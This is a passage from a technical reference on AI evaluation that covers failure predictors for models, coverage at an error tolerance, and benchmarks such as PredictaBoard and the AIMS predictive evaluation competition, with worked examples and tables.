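Pacchiardi and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of the ACL, a major language-processing conference, in July 2025. The competition they announced doesn't seem to have followed. As of September 2025, PredictaBoard's project page showed only the paper's results, with no competition or live leaderboard.

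PVR has not become a common score either. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which shares several authors with PredictaBoard, recommends the benchmark for weighing a model's quality against its predictor's, but its own tables of predictor results give Brier scores, or AUROC and calibration error, rather than PVR. Cencerrado and colleagues also cite PredictaBoard and report AUROC. These measures describe the predictor, so readers have to estimate how much work a pair can take on.

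The closest thing to a live contest comes from AIMS, a lab at Stanford, and it scores only the predictor. AIMS opened it in April 2026 with an August deadline, according to *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026). A later AIMS notice, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, gives a deadline of 20 November.

The rules in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* differ from PredictaBoard's in ways that would also improve a joint benchmark. Entrants submit code, and the organisers run it on test data that stay private. The questions come from benchmarks that are not in the training data. The program sees a description of the model and the question, along with a limited number of the model's results on other questions from the same benchmark. It makes its predictions with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of these results, and the final score is a weighted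 average of the six Brier scores:

0.1 × B₀ + 0.2 × (B₁ + B₃ + B₇ + B₁₅) + 0.1 × B₃₁

The small numbers matter to a buyer considering a new model, because a PredictaBoard baseline learns from a whole training split of results for each model. In the final evaluation, every entrant predicts the same outcomes, so nobody can gain by choosing a model that always fails. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable way to rank the predictors, but the winning predictor could still be of little use if the model is seldom right.

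## Telling whether the model or the predictor earned the score

A pair can have low coverage because its model is inaccurate or because its predictor is weak, and the joint score doesn't show which. To find out, an evaluator has to change either the model or the predictor and keep the other fixed. PredictaBoard's baselines allow this because they pair each of 41 models with the same 12 kinds of predictor.

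### Crossing models with predictors

A trained predictor forecasts one particular model's successes, so an evaluator can't simply reuse it for another model. The evaluator can train a new predictor for that model with the same input information, training instances and learning method.

1. Choose several models and several recipes.
2. Train a predictor for every combination, using the same training instances.
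3. Score every combination on the same test instances, with the same rule for setting the threshold.
4. Work out each model's perfect-ordering limit, a / (1 − e), where a is its accuracy and e the error tolerance.

The table shows made-up results for three models at a tolerance of 10%. AUROC is in brackets, and the coverages come from the bell-curve calculation used earlier for PredictaBoard.

| What the predictor sees | Model F (80% accurate) | Model G (70% accurate) | Model H (80% accurate) |
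|---|---|---|---|
| Question text | 42% (0.70) | 13% (0.70) | 4% (0.60) |
| Model's activations | 70% (0.80) | 43% (0.80) | 10% (0.62) |
| Finished answer | 79% (0.85) | 56% (0.85) | 18% (0.64) |
| Perfect-ordering limit | 89% | 78% | 89% |

Within a column, the model stays the same, so any change comes from the predictor. For F, switching the predictor's input from question text to activations adds 28 points of coverage. Within a row, the recipe stays the same. F and G have equal AUROCs in every row, so G's lower coverage comes from its lower accuracy. F and H are equally accurate, so H's coverage is lower because these recipes predict its failures less well.

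The limit shows how much a better predictor or a more accurate model could still add. G covers 13% with the question-text predictor. A better predictor could add at most 65 points, and gaining the remaining 22 would require a more accurate model. F with the finished-answer predictor has only about 10 points left to gain from the predictor and 11 from the model.

The grid can also divide the difference between two pairs into a share for the model and a share for the predictor, but the shares depend on which we change first. F with the finished-answer predictor covers 66 points more than G with the question-text predictor. Upgrading G's predictor first adds 43 points, and then changing the model adds 23. Changing the model first adds 29 points, and then upgrading the predictor adds 37. Reporting both orders is best, because a better predictor adds more points on some models than on others.

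Grading predictors by the share of the limit they reach would be a mistake. With activations, F reaches 79% of its limit and G only 55%, although both predictors have an AUROC of 0.80.

### When every predictor falls short

Model H falls far short of its limit with all three recipes. A buyer who has only these recipes should choose F. But the shortfall doesn't prove that H's failures are random. The predictors may lack the right information or may have had too few results to learn from. The image classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL covered nothing at a strict tolerance until researchers replaced its confidence score, which shows that a poor result can come from the predictor rather than the model.

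Running the model several times on each instance helps separate these explanations. Suppose H always succeeds on half of the instances and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is still 80%, and its perfect-ordering limit is still 89%. But before a run, a predictor could at best identify which half an instance belongs to. At a tolerance of 10%, the user could then accept the first half and a third of the second, for a coverage of 67%. That is the realistic limit for a predictor that works before the run, and H's 4% and 10% are still far below it.

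If H instead had an 80% chance on every instance, no such predictor could give it any coverage at this tolerance. A predictor that checks finished answers could still do better, because it has the run's output.

The evaluator can test whether more data would help by training the predictor on increasingly large portions of the results. If AUROC is still rising when all the results are used, the predictor needs more data. If AUROC has levelled off, as it did after about 2,560 questions for the activation probe of Cencerrado and colleagues, a different kind of predictor is more likely to help.

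### What the gap is made of

Rabanser and Papernot measure the gap between a pair and perfect ordering separately at each coverage c:

gap(c) = selective accuracy with perfect ordering − measured selective accuracy

If the predictor ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, selective accuracy at coverage c is 100% until c reaches the model's overall accuracy a, and a / c after that. At 60% coverage, the invoice pair from the start has a selective accuracy of 98%, which is 2 percentage points below this maximum. At 75% coverage, it is 6 points below. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC described earlier.

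They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | Errors on accepted instances that even the best possible model would make | Better labels, if the answer key is at fault; otherwise nothing |
| Model limits | Further errors that this model makes on accepted instances | A larger or better-trained model |
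| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong instances | A predictor that puts the instances in a better order |
| Sampling error | The luck of which instances are in the test | More test instances |
| Optimization and shift | Incomplete training, and new data that differ from the training data | Better training, and adapting the model to the new data |

The terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, so they are not shares of it. Suppose the invoice pair has a 2% error rate at 60% coverage, with half the errors due to illegible scans and half to the model's own mistakes. The first two terms are then 1 point each, which already accounts for the whole 2-point gap. If the best choice of 600 invoices would have had an error rate of 0.5%, ranking error adds another 1.5 points. The total is 3.5 points because ranking error includes some of the same mistakes again.

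The proof also contains a simpler split whose parts do sum to the gap. In this example, 1.5 points of the gap are ranking error, which a better predictor could remove. The other 0.5 would remain even if the predictor output the model's exact chance of success on every invoice.

The sampling term is too loose for small tests. In the proof, each estimated quantity can be off by up to √(ln(6/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of test instances and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 instances and 95% confidence, that is 4.9 points, more than twice the gap in the example. The five terms are more useful as a list of causes to test than for calculation.

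### Why rescaling barely helps

A method that rescales confidence without changing the order of the instances can't reduce ranking error. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), tests this with every combination of three image classifiers and four sources of confidence on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The table gives the excess AURC, with the calibration error (the average distance between stated confidence and observed success rate) in brackets. Lower is better for both.

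| Source of confidence | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks, reduced the gap by about a quarter. Switching to ResNet-18 with its original confidence reduced the gap by more than 60%. A better model would therefore help someone using the small network more than any of these changes to the confidence score.

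But the last two methods don't hold the model fixed. Self-adaptive training retrains the network and changes the labels of uncertain examples as it goes. An ensemble can give different answers from any single member. Either method may change accuracy as well as ranking. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this problem for methods that act during training. A cleaner test would keep one network's answers and use the ensemble only to rank them.

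Temperature scaling can reorder many inputs. Rabanser and Papernot also argue that it can reorder very few, because any two inputs swap places only at isolated temperatures, but a large change in temperature can pass the points at which many different pairs swap. In the ImageNet comparisons, tuning the temperature for selective risk more than halved EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalised AURC. Temperature scaling is therefore worth trying on a classifier whose confidence scores rank inputs badly, provided the evaluator tunes it for ranking.

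### Testing the other causes

To test the effect of model limits in language models, Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Gemma 3, an open Google model. They used the probability of the first answer token as each model's confidence and tested both models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The larger model had the smaller gap on both tests, which they take as evidence that greater capacity reduces the gap.

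The last column below adds normalised AURC (0 is perfect ordering, 1 is uninformative), calculated from their figures.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The normalised score doesn't improve with model size. The larger model has fewer failures to misrank, but its confidence ranks answers no better. In this comparison, the improvement in the unnormalised score came from the model, and the predictor has as much room to improve as before.

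To test the effect of irreducible noise, they sorted the MMLU questions by how much people and language models agreed on them. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. An uninformative predictor can't score worse than about 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's confidence was close to useless on the noisiest quarter. It is less clear that noise was the cause, because disagreement also picks out questions that are hard but have a clear answer, which a better model or predictor might handle. The evidence from images is more direct. Selective accuracy was lower on photographs whose human labellers disagreed more.

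The tests of distribution shift used photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at increasing severity, and cancer images from a hospital that had not supplied training data. The gap widened as the corruption got more severe, and it was larger on the new hospital's images. If a pair's score drops on new data, an evaluator should therefore measure accuracy and AUROC separately on that data, since either may have fallen.

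An evaluator can test for ranking error without a second model. The evaluator trains a small network on the model's internal features to predict its failures, then checks whether this network gets a lower Brier score than the model's own confidence. If it does, the features contain information about failures that the confidence missed. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage grew during training for ordinary confidence but stayed about the same for self-adaptive training and ensembles. On a harder set of car photographs, it stayed about the same only for ensembles.

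When the small network can't improve on the model's confidence, the network may be too weak to find the pattern, so Rabanser and Papernot go too far in concluding that the model is effectively at its limit. Their results show the change in advantage since the first round of training, so a level line doesn't mean there was no advantage. Their formula limits ranking error to √(2 × advantage), which is loose enough that an advantage of just 0.005 in Brier score allows a ranking error of up to 10 points. The proof also omits a division by coverage that would loosen the limit further at low coverage.

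### A contest that fixes the models

AIMS chooses the AI systems in the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, so only the predictor varies. A system here means a model with a particular reasoning setting and version of the software that runs it, so one model can appear as several systems.

The final score averages Brier scores at six budgets, from 0 to 31 of a system's results on a benchmark. Each step up in budget has equal weight, so going from no results to one counts as much as going from 15 to 31. AIMS gives the example of a predictor whose Brier score falls from 0.22 with no results to 0.09 with 31, for an overall score of 0.14. An entrant's program can choose which results to see. The platform offers questions one at a time, and the program either requests the outcome or permanently skips the question.

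Requiring every entrant to predict the same systems removes the advantage of choosing a model that always fails. Suppose one system is right 5% of the time and another 50%. A predictor that always gives the system's average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.0475 on the first and 0.25 on the second, where lower is better. If entrants could choose, they would all choose the first. Because everyone has to predict both, the low score on the first gives nobody an advantage. The first system also has little effect on the ranking, since even a perfect predictor would beat the constant prediction by only 0.0475 on it.

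A deployer still can't tell from the winning score which system to use, how often that system is right, or how much work it could take on. The score may not even identify the best predictor for a user with a strict error limit. In the earlier example, model A has two informative predictors, P with a Brier score of 0.138 and Q with 0.126, so Q would win. But at an error tolerance of 5%, P lets the user accept half of the instances, while Q lets them accept none.

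AIMS could close much of this gap with data it already has. Every entry predicts the same systems, so the results cover every pairing of predictor and system. If AIMS published each system's accuracy next to each predictor's Brier score, readers could calculate the average benefit, ½ × (accuracy − Brier score). To calculate coverage at a tolerance, they would also need the individual predictions and outcomes. During development, entrants see scores for each system and benchmark under anonymous labels, but those tables are private. The competition's page lists no final results yet.

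### How much newer predictors add

The ADeLe comparison in the previous section used the same 15 models for every predictor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes how ADeLe uses a language model to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on each of the 18 scales. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where the tested model's ability is only 2, that model will probably fail, and the ratings also show why. Because the ratings describe only the question, a crossed test can use the same set for every model.

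For a model that is right 70% of the time, the bell-curve calculation uses the average AUROCs on new tasks to estimate coverage at a tolerance of 10%. Coverage is about 45% with the ability ratings (AUROC 0.81), 39% with the fine-tuned language model (0.79) and 24% with word embeddings (0.74). These figures are rough, but they suggest that raising AUROC by 0.07 could nearly double coverage. However, the user has to pay for the ratings, and rating a question on 18 scales may cost more than running the model on it.

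In the supplement to the 2026 version in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues write that external predictors beat a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. They cite Schellaert and colleagues, who found this on more than 100 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. In the GPT-3 experiment described at the start of this reference, however, self-confidence did slightly better at every model size. Which kind is better probably depends on the model and the task, so a crossed test should include both. Zhou and colleagues also write that ADeLe's predictors could compete on PredictaBoard, but they give no joint scores for them.

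A model can also rate itself on more than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including effort and ability. Effort was often the most predictive rating, with high effort pointing to failure. The best single rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, although choosing the best rating after seeing the results inflates the gain.

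A learned combination of all seven ratings did better still. It raised AUROC on hard tasks by 0.107 for the three proprietary models and 0.169 for the nine open ones, compared with a predictor that used only confidence. A plain average of the ratings made predictions worse, so a user needs labelled results to learn the weights. PredictaBoard's rules would not allow these ratings because they come after the answer.

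Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked models to reflect before answering and let them decline. These are the accuracies on the hard questions that each model chose to answer:

| Model | Must answer everything | Reflects on confidence | Reflects on confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 35.2% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 45.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.8% | 53.2% |

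The predictor may not account for all of the gain for Claude and DeepSeek. The paper also scores the decisions to decline with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have failed with the share of its failures that it avoided by declining. If the models' answers had stayed the same, the accuracies in the last column would imply an F1 of at least 0.62 for Claude and 0.63 for DeepSeek, but the reported values are 0.58 and 0.48. Unless the paper averaged the scores in a way that explains the difference, reflection also changed some of the answers, and part of the gain came from the model.

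Gemini's ratings before answering were informative, but it almost never declined to answer. Its problem was in how it used the ratings, not in the model or the predictor. A user who applied a separate threshold to those ratings might get much better results from the same model and predictor.

The choice of questions also affects the predictor's score. Failures were easier to predict on factual recall tasks than on reasoning tasks, even with the best rating for each. A predictor that scores better on one benchmark than on another may just have had easier failures to predict, so every cell of a crossed grid needs the same test instances.

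### Choosing a model for each instance

RouterBench, a benchmark for systems that send each query to one of several language models, scores the choice among models, so it doesn't need to pick a single best pair. A router can do better than any pair it draws on. In the earlier example at a tolerance of 5%, A + P covers 500 of 1,000 instances and B + R covers 600. If 400 of these are the same, a router could send B the 600 that B + R accepts, with 12 errors, and send A the 100 that only A + P accepts, with about 5 errors if A's error rate on them is typical of A + P. Coverage is then 70% at a risk of 2.4%. The gain is larger when the pairs accept fewer of the same instances, so the best pair to combine with B + R may rank low on its own.
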